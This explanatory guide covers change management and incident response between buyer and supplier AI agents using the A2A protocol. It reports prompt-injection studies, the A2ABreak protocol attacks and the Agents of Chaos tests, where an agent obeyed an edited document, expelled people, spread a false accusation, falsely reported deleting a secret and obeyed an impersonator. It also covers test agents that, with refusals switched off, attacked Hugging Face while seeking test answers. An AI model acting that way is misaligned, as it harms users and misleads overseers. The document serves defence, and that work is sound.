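If someone has stolen the old key, there should be no overlap, because the thief could use it to announce a "new" key of their own. The specification also advises clients to verify at least one signature, so a client that stops at one would accept a false card signed only with the stolen key. The supplier has to warn its partners through a channel that doesn't depend on the key, such as a phone number in the agreement. The partners then repeat the identity checks they made when they first connected.

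*AgentRFC* (2026), which tests five agent protocols against security principles, notes that A2A does not specify how to revoke credentials. King and colleagues would require each organisation to define its own rules for issuing, replacing and revoking credentials. The buyer and supplier can write such rules into their agreement.

The buyer should file the supplier's delivery record under the supplier's verified company identity, not its key. Otherwise, a supplier would lose its good record after a routine key replacement, and a cheat could switch keys to escape a bad one.

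### Gateways that translate

If the supplier can't upgrade, a gateway can translate between the two versions, or between two different protocols. When the supplier's agent sends a signed message in the 0.3 format, the gateway checks the signature, rewrites the message in the 1.0 format and forwards it to the buyer. The supplier's signature covers only the original text, so the gateway has to sign the translation. The buyer now depends on the gateway to report truthfully what the supplier sent. The compatibility mode in an A2A server also translates, but it runs on the supplier's own system, so the buyer doesn't have to trust another party.

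King and colleagues warn that translation between protocols must preserve identity and delegated authority, and that investigators must still be able to trace an action to whoever caused it. Suppose a credential limits the supplier's agent to orders of up to $5,000, but the other protocol has no field for a limit. The gateway should reject the message, because dropping the limit would make the agent appear to have unlimited authority.

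The buyer can rely less on other parties' gateways by running its own. If someone else runs the gateway, the buyer can ask for the original signed message along with each translation and check a sample of the translations against the originals. These safeguards make sense for large orders, but for small ones it may be cheaper to wait until the supplier upgrades.

### Agreeing on meanings

Version numbers don't track changes in what words mean. If a supplier starts using "unit" to mean a crate, an order for 18 units will still have the right format and a valid signature.

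One way to prevent this is to identify the rules by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from their text. Changing a single character produces a different hash. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro et al., 2024) uses this idea in a system called Agora. Agents first negotiate in ordinary language. For requests that recur, they write the rules in a protocol document and generate code to follow them, so later exchanges don't need a language model. Each message contains the document's hash, the request and at least one address where the receiver can download the document. The receiver checks that the download matches the hash, then stores it for future use.

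Under this system, nobody can quietly edit the rules. But two agents can hold the same document and interpret it differently, as the buyer and supplier did with the date 03-07-2026. The document also comes from another organisation, so it may contain a prompt injection.

The *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025) partly addresses the problem of interpretation. After two agents negotiate a protocol and write code for it, they agree on test data and test the code together. The paper leaves open how to reward agents for publishing the protocols they negotiate. Researchers still study Agora, including in *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) and *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026), but companies have mostly settled on A2A, whose format people agree on in advance.

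The buyer and supplier can borrow the idea without adopting Agora. They can write a glossary with a few worked examples, such as an order for 18 bags due on 3 July, and put the glossary's hash in every order. If the hash changes, the software stops until both agents have read the new examples correctly.

### Testing and releasing a change

A conformance test sends prepared messages to an agent and checks its replies against the specification. It can catch a missing field or a wrong status, but not a flaw in the specification itself. The A2A project maintains a kit for testing agents together.

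In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws of that kind. They used language models to turn the text of A2A 1.0 into a formal map with 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched it for attacks that break none of the protocol's rules. They found 11, all of which work even when both sides turn on every optional safeguard. In one, a client adds tasks to another client's conversation by using that conversation's identifier, because the specification never ties a conversation to an owner. The specification requires a server to check authorisation on every request, so a careful supplier might block this attack. But it leaves the details to each supplier, and a server could pass a conformance test without the right check. The researchers reported the two most severe problems to A2A's maintainers, and both groups are working on fixes.

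In a staged rollout, the supplier sends a small share of its orders to the new version while the old one handles the rest. Suppose the old version gets 10% of orders wrong and the new one 30%. In ten trial orders, the new version would make at least one error 97% of the time, but a version as good as the old one would do so 65% of the time. If the supplier cancels the rollout at the third error, it will catch the worse version 62% of the time and wrongly reject an equally good one 7% of the time. Ten orders are therefore enough to detect a very high error rate, but too few to show that the new version is as good as the old one.

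The supplier also needs a way to roll back to the old version. Rolling back doesn't reverse orders the new version has already placed. The old version may also be unable to read jobs that began in the new format, so the supplier should finish or cancel those jobs first. It shouldn't roll back automatically to a version with a known security hole, because an attacker could cause failures to bring that version back.

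### After a change of model

The buyer may not notice when the supplier replaces the model behind its agent. An Agent Card has a field for the agent's version, but the supplier fills it in. The agreement should therefore require the supplier to give notice of changes, and define which changes count, because a supplier may adjust its agent's instructions every day. A sensible list would include a new model, new tools and any new authority to commit money.

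If the buyer relies on attestation, it needs a new one, because the old fingerprint no longer matches. The record of 18 good jobs and 2 bad ones is still partly useful, since it reflects the supplier's honesty as well as the old model's behaviour. The buyer can keep a fraction k of it in the Beta rule:

score = (k × good + 1) / (k × (good + bad) + 2)

Keeping a quarter of the record leaves 4.5 good jobs and 0.5 bad ones, and the score falls from 0.86 to 0.79. Because the score is now based on much less evidence, the 95% range for the true success rate widens from 70–97% to 44–98% under the rule's assumptions.

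The buyer breaks even at a score of 0.8, so it would now expect to lose about $4 on a $1,000 order. It can put the supplier on probation instead, starting with $100 orders, where the expected loss is about 36 cents. One good delivery would raise the score to 0.81, and four would bring it back to 0.86. Since good conduct on small orders is weak evidence of good conduct on large ones, the buyer should increase order sizes in steps.

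The formula doesn't determine k. It might be a quarter when the supplier switches to a model from a different developer, and three quarters after a minor update. After several updates, the buyer can compare the supplier's results before and after each one and adjust k.

Discounting moves every score towards 0.5, which helps bad suppliers. For example, the score of a supplier with 5 good jobs and 15 bad ones would rise from 0.27 to 0.32. Such a supplier could even announce trivial updates to get its record discounted. The buyer can prevent this by using the lower of the old and discounted scores.

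A buyer should take the same care with its own models. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a scanner that uses a language model to detect manipulative Agent Cards. On artificial test cards, it caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of attacks, depending on which of nine models it used. A buyer that replaces the model in such a scanner should retest the scanner. The buyer should also rescan a trusted supplier's card whenever the card changes, because an attacker who takes over the supplier's website can replace the card.

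### After a change of owner

Under Ethereum's ERC-8004 standard, someone can buy an agent's reputation. The registry stores ratings under the agent's number, which stays the same when the owner sells the agent's token. The new owner can then change the agent's registration file to point to different software.

The formulas for repeated trade suggest that a cheat might pay the most for such a name. If δ is 0.9, an honest owner can expect to earn $1,000 from the buyer. An owner that always delivers short can expect $923 if the buyer catches one short delivery in four, but $1,579 if it catches only one in ten. So if the buyer checks less often because a supplier has a good record, that record can become worth more to a cheat than to an honest company.

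Token transfers are public, so the buyer can ignore ratings from before the latest transfer. But the seller could hand over its private key instead of transferring the token, and the blockchain would not record it. A company can also change owners while keeping its name, keys and software. The agreement should therefore require notice of any change of control and let the buyer withdraw.

If the same staff still run the same warehouse after an honest change of ownership, throwing away the supplier's whole record would be too harsh. The buyer can give the record less weight and count every delivery for the first month. If the buyer can't find out who the new owner is, it should treat the supplier as a stranger.

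### Who may change the rules

The buyer and supplier control their own glossary, but not A2A. On 17 August 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which the Linux Foundation hosts, took over the protocol. According to Techzine, AAIF has a Governing Board, which handles strategy, budget and membership policy, and a Technical Committee. A2A and MCP keep their own technical steering committees, according to Forkast. In AAIF's early account of its work, members were still discussing which decisions belonged to the board and which to the Technical Committee.

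Most companies that use A2A have no direct say in a new version. In practice, they consent by upgrading, and they can refuse only while their partners still accept the old version. The abstract for a talk by two A2A maintainers at AGNTCon+MCPCon Europe presents support for several versions at once as an alternative to a "forced cutover". But SDK developers also affect how long companies can wait. When the Java SDK's developers initially dropped support for version 0.3, they left its users less time to migrate, whatever the committee intended.

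Formal notice of breaking changes is also weak. The specification's appendix includes a timetable for removing old names, but only as an example. It allows removal from version 0.5.0 at the earliest, and version 1.0 is already past that point. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), the announcement of the move, gives no notice period for breaking changes. The buyer and supplier should set their own, for example 90 days during which both versions must work.

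AAIF argues that shared governance protects users from depending on one vendor's plans. More than 150 organisations, many of them competitors, support A2A, and they might leave if Google alone controlled it. Large vendors can also pay for SDKs and testing, and spread a standard quickly. IBM merged its rival protocol into A2A in 2025, so other companies did not have to support both.

The main objection is that competing vendors may still share interests that their customers don't. They may prefer optional safeguards because mandatory ones would cost them money or slow adoption. Small firms can join the foundation, and 79 silver members joined in February (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). But membership does little for a coffee roaster with no engineer to send to technical meetings. Anyone can publish an alternative version of an open protocol, but it is of little use unless their partners adopt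 it too.

Vendor leadership seems acceptable for message formats, where nearly everyone benefits from a single standard. Vendor leadership is a weaker basis for rules about liability or evidence, which the buyer and supplier should settle in their own contract. AAIF has little track record to judge, since it took over A2A five months after version 1.0 came out.

### Which mechanisms exist today

| Mechanism | State in December 2026 |
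|---|---|
| Version lists, version numbers in requests and compatibility modes | Available in A2A 1.0 software |
| Signed Agent Cards with several signatures | Part of A2A 1.0, but optional |
| Codes that cover the whole opening exchange | Borrowed from TLS, which protects connections but not stored cards |
| Overlapping keys | Borrowed from older network security, with timing left to each company |
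| Staged rollout and rollback | Ordinary software practice that companies can apply to agents |
| Gateways that preserve delegated authority between protocols | Described in an Internet-Draft |
| Protocols identified by a hash | Demonstrated in research |
| Joint testing of protocols that agents negotiate | Proposed |
| Discounted records and probation after a change | Choices for each buyer, with no common standard |

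### A checklist for the day of a change

1. Confirm the change with a known contact at the other company, without using contact details from the message that announced it.
2. Write down exactly what is changing, and postpone any other updates.
3. Finish or cancel open orders, then set a low limit on new ones.
4. Fetch the new Agent Card, check its signature with a key already on file, and compare it with the saved copy.
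5. Check that the protocol version meets the agreed minimum and that any promised support for older versions works.
6. Run the conformance tests and the glossary examples on both sides.
7. For a new key, set the date on which the old one stops working. If someone has stolen the old key, block it immediately.
8. For a new model or owner, get a fresh attestation if the agreement calls for one, discount the old record and set a limit for the probation period.
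9. Send a few small orders first. Agree beforehand how many failures will stop the rollout and who can order a rollback.
10. Archive the old card, public keys, glossary and logs, because a dispute over an earlier order may depend on them.

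## Detecting, containing and repairing a breakdown

Dealings between two groups can break down even when neither has changed its protocol, model or keys. If a coffee order doesn't arrive, the agents may have misunderstood each other, the supplier may have cheated, or an outsider may have tampered with one of the agents. Each cause calls for a different response, but the buyer can't tell at first which one it is.

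### Silent misunderstandings

In the misread order, the buyer's agent expects 18 bags on 7 March and the supplier's agent schedules 18 crates for 3 July. Until 7 March, when nothing arrives, both agents report that the order is on track. If the buyer's agent only records a bad job, an honest supplier's score falls from 0.86 to 0.83, and the buyer still doesn't know about the crates due in July.

The buyer can learn more by asking the supplier what it has to deliver, and when, before revealing its own reading of the order. An answer of "18 crates on 3 July" suggests an honest mistake, because the supplier is promising more coffee than the buyer wanted. A warehouse booking that the supplier made before the complaint would be stronger evidence of one. Reid and colleagues recommend logging both each message and what each agent inferred from it, which would preserve this kind of evidence.

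They also suggest that both agents acknowledge the terms before committing. To be useful, the acknowledgement has to restate the order in a different form, because agents that only repeat "18" and "03-07-2026" to each other will confirm the mistake. Giving the total weight and spelling out the month will reveal the mismatch before anything ships.

### Late betrayal

In a late betrayal, an agent behaves well until the stakes are high and then cheats. Reid and colleagues support this idea with game theory rather than a documented case. They cite a 1982 paper by David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson about a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times.

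If each player knows that the other is purely selfish, both will cheat in the last round. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. But Kreps and his co-authors showed that if there is even a small chance that a player sincerely repays cooperation with cooperation, a selfish player can gain by behaving the same way until near the end. Both an honest supplier and a patient cheat would therefore build a long good record.

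The buyer can still work out the largest order it can safely place. When δ is 0.9, the supplier expects about $900 of profit from future $1,000 orders. Suppose cheating gains the supplier $200 per $1,000 ordered. If the buyer counts every bag, cheating on a single order pays only when the order exceeds $4,500. If the buyer counts one delivery in four, that limit falls to $1,125. A buyer that normally orders $1,000 of coffee should therefore count every bag in a larger order, and ask for a bond if the order exceeds $4,500.

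The buyer can look at which orders went wrong to tell betrayal from error. The supplier filled 2 of its 20 orders badly. If mistakes are random, the chance that both fell on the two largest orders is 1 in 190. That pattern would be suspicious but not conclusive, because large orders may also be harder to fill.

The direction of the errors also helps the buyer tell honest mistakes from cheating, because honest miscounts should sometimes produce too many bags. If extra bags are as likely as missing ones, five mistakes would all favour the supplier only about 3% of the time. Two mistakes would both favour the supplier 25% of the time, so the buyer can't conclude much from two short deliveries.

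### False beliefs and hostile instructions

The agents that searched for a made-up contact list were part of AI Village, a public experiment with models from several companies. Reid and colleagues report that four agents spent four days on the search, more than eight hours each. The error spread even though the models came from different companies. The warning sign was that nobody could trace the list to a source.

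Hostile instructions can spread in a similar way, but they usually leave different signs. An agent may do something unrelated to its task soon after it reads outside text, or pass that text on for no good reason. Each organisation may see only one odd action, so the pattern may go unnoticed until several compare records.

Riegler and Gautam (2026) examined 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from 72 hours in January 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Their paper, *Risk Assessment Report: Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, reports 506 prompt injection attacks aimed at agents reading the site, about 2.2% of the posts and comments. According to Reid and colleagues, one account had posted 60 duplicates. A security flaw also let people edit existing posts without logging in, so a post could become hostile after an agent had checked it.

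Later studies give higher figures, though they don't all measure the same thing. *No Agent's Land* classed 18.28% of 228,684 posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, a much broader category than prompt injection. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026) found injections in 10.07% of 137,014 items. It also reported a rate of 18.85% in a smaller sample, but the figures given for that sample, 4,209 injections in 47,735 items, work out to 8.8%. Keane also says that a single agent skewed the results.

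All these figures count attempts, not agents that obeyed. It is also unclear how many independent groups used Moltbook. Reid and colleagues note that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million registered agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that one operator can cheaply run many agents and deny owning them.

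In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when an agent does obey. They gave six agents email accounts, file storage, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tested them, often by trying to make them misbehave.

One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. Ash saved a link to the document, which the researcher could still edit. After the researcher added new rules, Ash removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the document to another agent without being asked. A hash like the one that protects the buyer and supplier's glossary would have revealed the edits, but Ash's software would still have needed to refuse to follow the changed document.

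In another test, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and made a false accusation against a named person. Ash sent the accusation to its entire mailing list, and worried recipients were asking about it within minutes.

The study was designed to show that such failures were possible, not to measure how often they happen. Some attacks failed. For example, one agent decoded a hidden instruction meant for other agents and refused to broadcast it. Most of the agents belonged to the same research project, so the experiment is only a rough guide to dealings between companies.

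### When each side has half the record

Even a harmless fault can be hard to trace. Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons: the record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to find in a complete record, or the harm may result from many reasonable actions, with no decisive step. Between companies, the record usually starts out incomplete because each company holds only its own part.

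This happened in July 2026 after AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the security company ElcomSoft, OpenAI had switched off the agents' refusals to help with cyberattacks, and the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the company still didn't know who was operating them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether it had been affected. On 19 July, OpenAI identified part of the attack in its own investigation and began revoking credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had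 found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, so the delay wasn't due to a lack of data. The companies made the connection when they discussed credentials both had found. After an incident, organisations should therefore exchange details they can match, such as times, network addresses and fingerprints of stolen credentials. Such an exchange might not have worked on 16 July, because OpenAI had not yet found its part of the evidence. The case also involved an attack rather than a failed business relationship, so it is useful mainly as an example of tracing.

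For a disputed coffee order, the two companies can match their records by order number. The comparison tells them what to investigate first.

| Buyer's record | Supplier's record | First thing to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Sent "18" | Received "18" and read it as crates | Different meanings |
| Sent "18" | Received "180" | A gateway that changed the message, or a false record |
| Sent an order | No order | A lost message or a deleted record |
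| No order | Received an order with a valid signature | A stolen key, or a copy of the buyer's agent that keeps no log |

If the buyer signed the message, the signature will match only the original text, which helps settle the second case. Tracing a hostile instruction may require records from more companies. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each piece of data with its origin and keeping the label as the data passes between agents. Investigators can then follow the labels back to the source, but only if every company along the way has preserved them.

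### How withdrawal can spread

When one agent stops dealing with another, other agents may do the same, even if the first agent's reason was mistaken. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Ash published an account of how it had dealt with a researcher's secret. An agent from outside the laboratory then put Ash on an "arrests" list for credential theft, although the researcher had asked Ash to delete the secret. Any agent that relied on the list would have had a false reason to avoid Ash.

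A simple model shows how such a withdrawal might spread. Suppose groups A and B each have four agents. In group A, A1 trades with A2, A2 with A3, and A3 with A4. Group B has the same arrangement. A1 stops trading because of a false alarm. Every other agent stops once a set share of its partners has stopped.

If the share is one half and there is no link between the groups, A2 stops because it has lost one of its two partners. A3 and A4 then stop for the same reason, but group B is unaffected. If A4 also trades with B1, the withdrawal spreads to group B through that link and all eight agents stop.

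If the link connects A2 and B2 instead, A2 has three partners and loses only one, so it keeps trading and A1 is the only agent that stops. The table gives the total number of agents that stop, including A1.

| Share of partners that must stop | No link between groups | A4 trades with B1 | A2 trades with B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| One half | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

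A link between groups can spread a withdrawal from trade, but it can also help stop one by giving an agent another partner to fall back on. Cutting every link to a troubled group may make its remaining members more likely to stop trading with one another.

This model is an illustration, not evidence about deployed agents. Real companies depend on some partners more than others, and they may ask why a partner has left. Still, the model suggests that agents shouldn't count a temporary pause as a withdrawal. If A2 had followed that rule while A1's operator checked the alarm, nobody else would have stopped in any of the nine cases.

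### The order of the response

A company that finds a serious problem can usually respond in this order:

1. **Pause the affected link.** Hold open orders and block new ones between the two agents, but keep dealing with other partners. Make sure the pause reaches any helper agents, since these can keep running after someone stops the agent that launched them.
2. **Preserve and exchange records.** Copy the logs, instructions and memory before restarting an agent, because it may overwrite them. The companies should exchange hashes of their records before they exchange the records themselves. Neither can then change its account after seeing the other's.
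3. **Trace the cause.** Compare the records, then send the disputed message to copies of both agents several times. If the supplier's agent reads "18" as crates in nine tests out of ten, it probably made an honest mistake.
4. **Revoke access.** Cancel any credentials and permissions that the fault or attacker could still use.
5. **Notify partners.** Tell anyone who may have received the bad data or instructions what happened and what they should check.
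6. **Compensate.** Apply the agreement's dispute clause and correct any bad ratings that resulted from the mistake. The companies might share the cost of an ambiguous date, while a supplier that cheated should pay the buyer's full loss.
7. **Resume with small orders.** Repair the fault and test the connection before raising the limit again.

Detection, containment and repair don't have to happen in a fixed order. A company that suspects a stolen key should revoke it before tracing the theft, but still save a record of what the key could do and when anyone last used it.

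Investigators should also check what an agent did, not just what it reports. Ash said it had deleted the researcher's secret, but it had only reset its own email program. Ash's owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. A supplier's agent that reports a refund may be wrong in the same way, so the buyer should check its own bank account.

AI can speed up the investigation of an attack. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the attackers' actions in hours instead of days, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*. SecurityBrief UK reports that this analysis helped separate real damage from decoys. People can check the agents' conclusions against the original logs.

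A first notice to partners should state what the company doesn't know yet. Hugging Face said in its first disclosure that it was still assessing whether customer or partner data had been affected, and it later corrected its account of how long the attack had lasted. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that incidents involving their agents had gone further than they first reported (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). A partner that closes its investigation after the first notice may therefore miss part of the damage.

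How many small orders the companies need depends on how often the fault appeared. If the supplier's agent used to misread every order, one correct order is good evidence of a repair. If it misread one order in ten, an unrepaired agent would still have about a 5% chance of getting 29 orders in a row right. Running the old orders through a test system would be much faster than waiting for 29 real deliveries.

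If a seller betrays a buyer late in their relationship, its good conduct on small orders afterward is weak evidence that it can be trusted with large ones, so the buyer should require a bond before placing large orders again. Apologies and repayment may also help, but Chen tested them only between members of the same group.

### When to cut off an agent automatically

An automatic cut-off can limit losses before a person responds, but when breakdowns are rare, most alarms may be false. Suppose one hour in 1,000 contains a breakdown, and a monitor catches 99% of breakdowns but also raises an alarm in 1% of normal hours. In 1,000 hours, it will raise about one true alarm and ten false ones, so about 9% of its alarms will be true.

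Suppose a person takes an hour to check each alarm. If the buyer keeps placing one $1,000 order a minute during a real breakdown and all 60 deliveries arrive short, it loses $12,000. If it stops during a false alarm and can't replace the orders, it gives up $3,000 of profit. Stopping is worthwhile only if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 20%, so the buyer should keep trading.

The answer changes if the buyer can place the same orders an hour later. If each delay costs $5, a false alarm costs only $300, and stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a real breakdown is above about 2.4%. Where possible, an automatic cut-off should therefore delay orders rather than cancel them, and a person should decide whether to end the relationship.

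People can overreact too. In *Agents of Chaos*, an owner shut down one of two agents that kept replying to each other, fearing an endless loop, but a user had been prompting them every few messages. When the researchers later deliberately created a similar exchange, it lasted at least nine days but used only about 60,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. A spending limit would have contained the problem without shutting down either agent.

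An attacker may also trigger a cut-off deliberately. One researcher changed their Discord name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed the deception in the original channel, where it could see that the account was still the researcher's. But when the researcher opened a new private channel, Ash accepted the false identity and followed instructions to delete its memory files. A competitor might similarly pose as a buyer and send false complaints about a supplier to get it cut off.

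The supplier's partners should therefore act only on complaints that carry a verified signature and refer to a real order. They should also count repeated complaints from one principal as a single complaint, for the same reason they should discount fake reviewers. They can still pause an order based on their own evidence, such as a request to pay an unknown account.

Checking an alarm requires an independent source. In another test, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that someone had stolen the owner's Discord account. Both agents refused to follow the email's instructions, but they checked the claim by sending a message to the same Discord account that was reported stolen. A thief could have given the same reassuring answer. The agents also treated their agreement with each other as reassurance, although both were relying on that account.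 A call to a phone number in the supply agreement would have been a better check.

Warnings between agents are still useful. Doug once told Mira that a researcher's requests looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira agreed to be more careful, even though nobody had told them to share warnings. A company that receives a warning can check its recent orders and lower its limits for a day. If it finds nothing wrong and the sender provides no evidence, it should restore the limits automatically.
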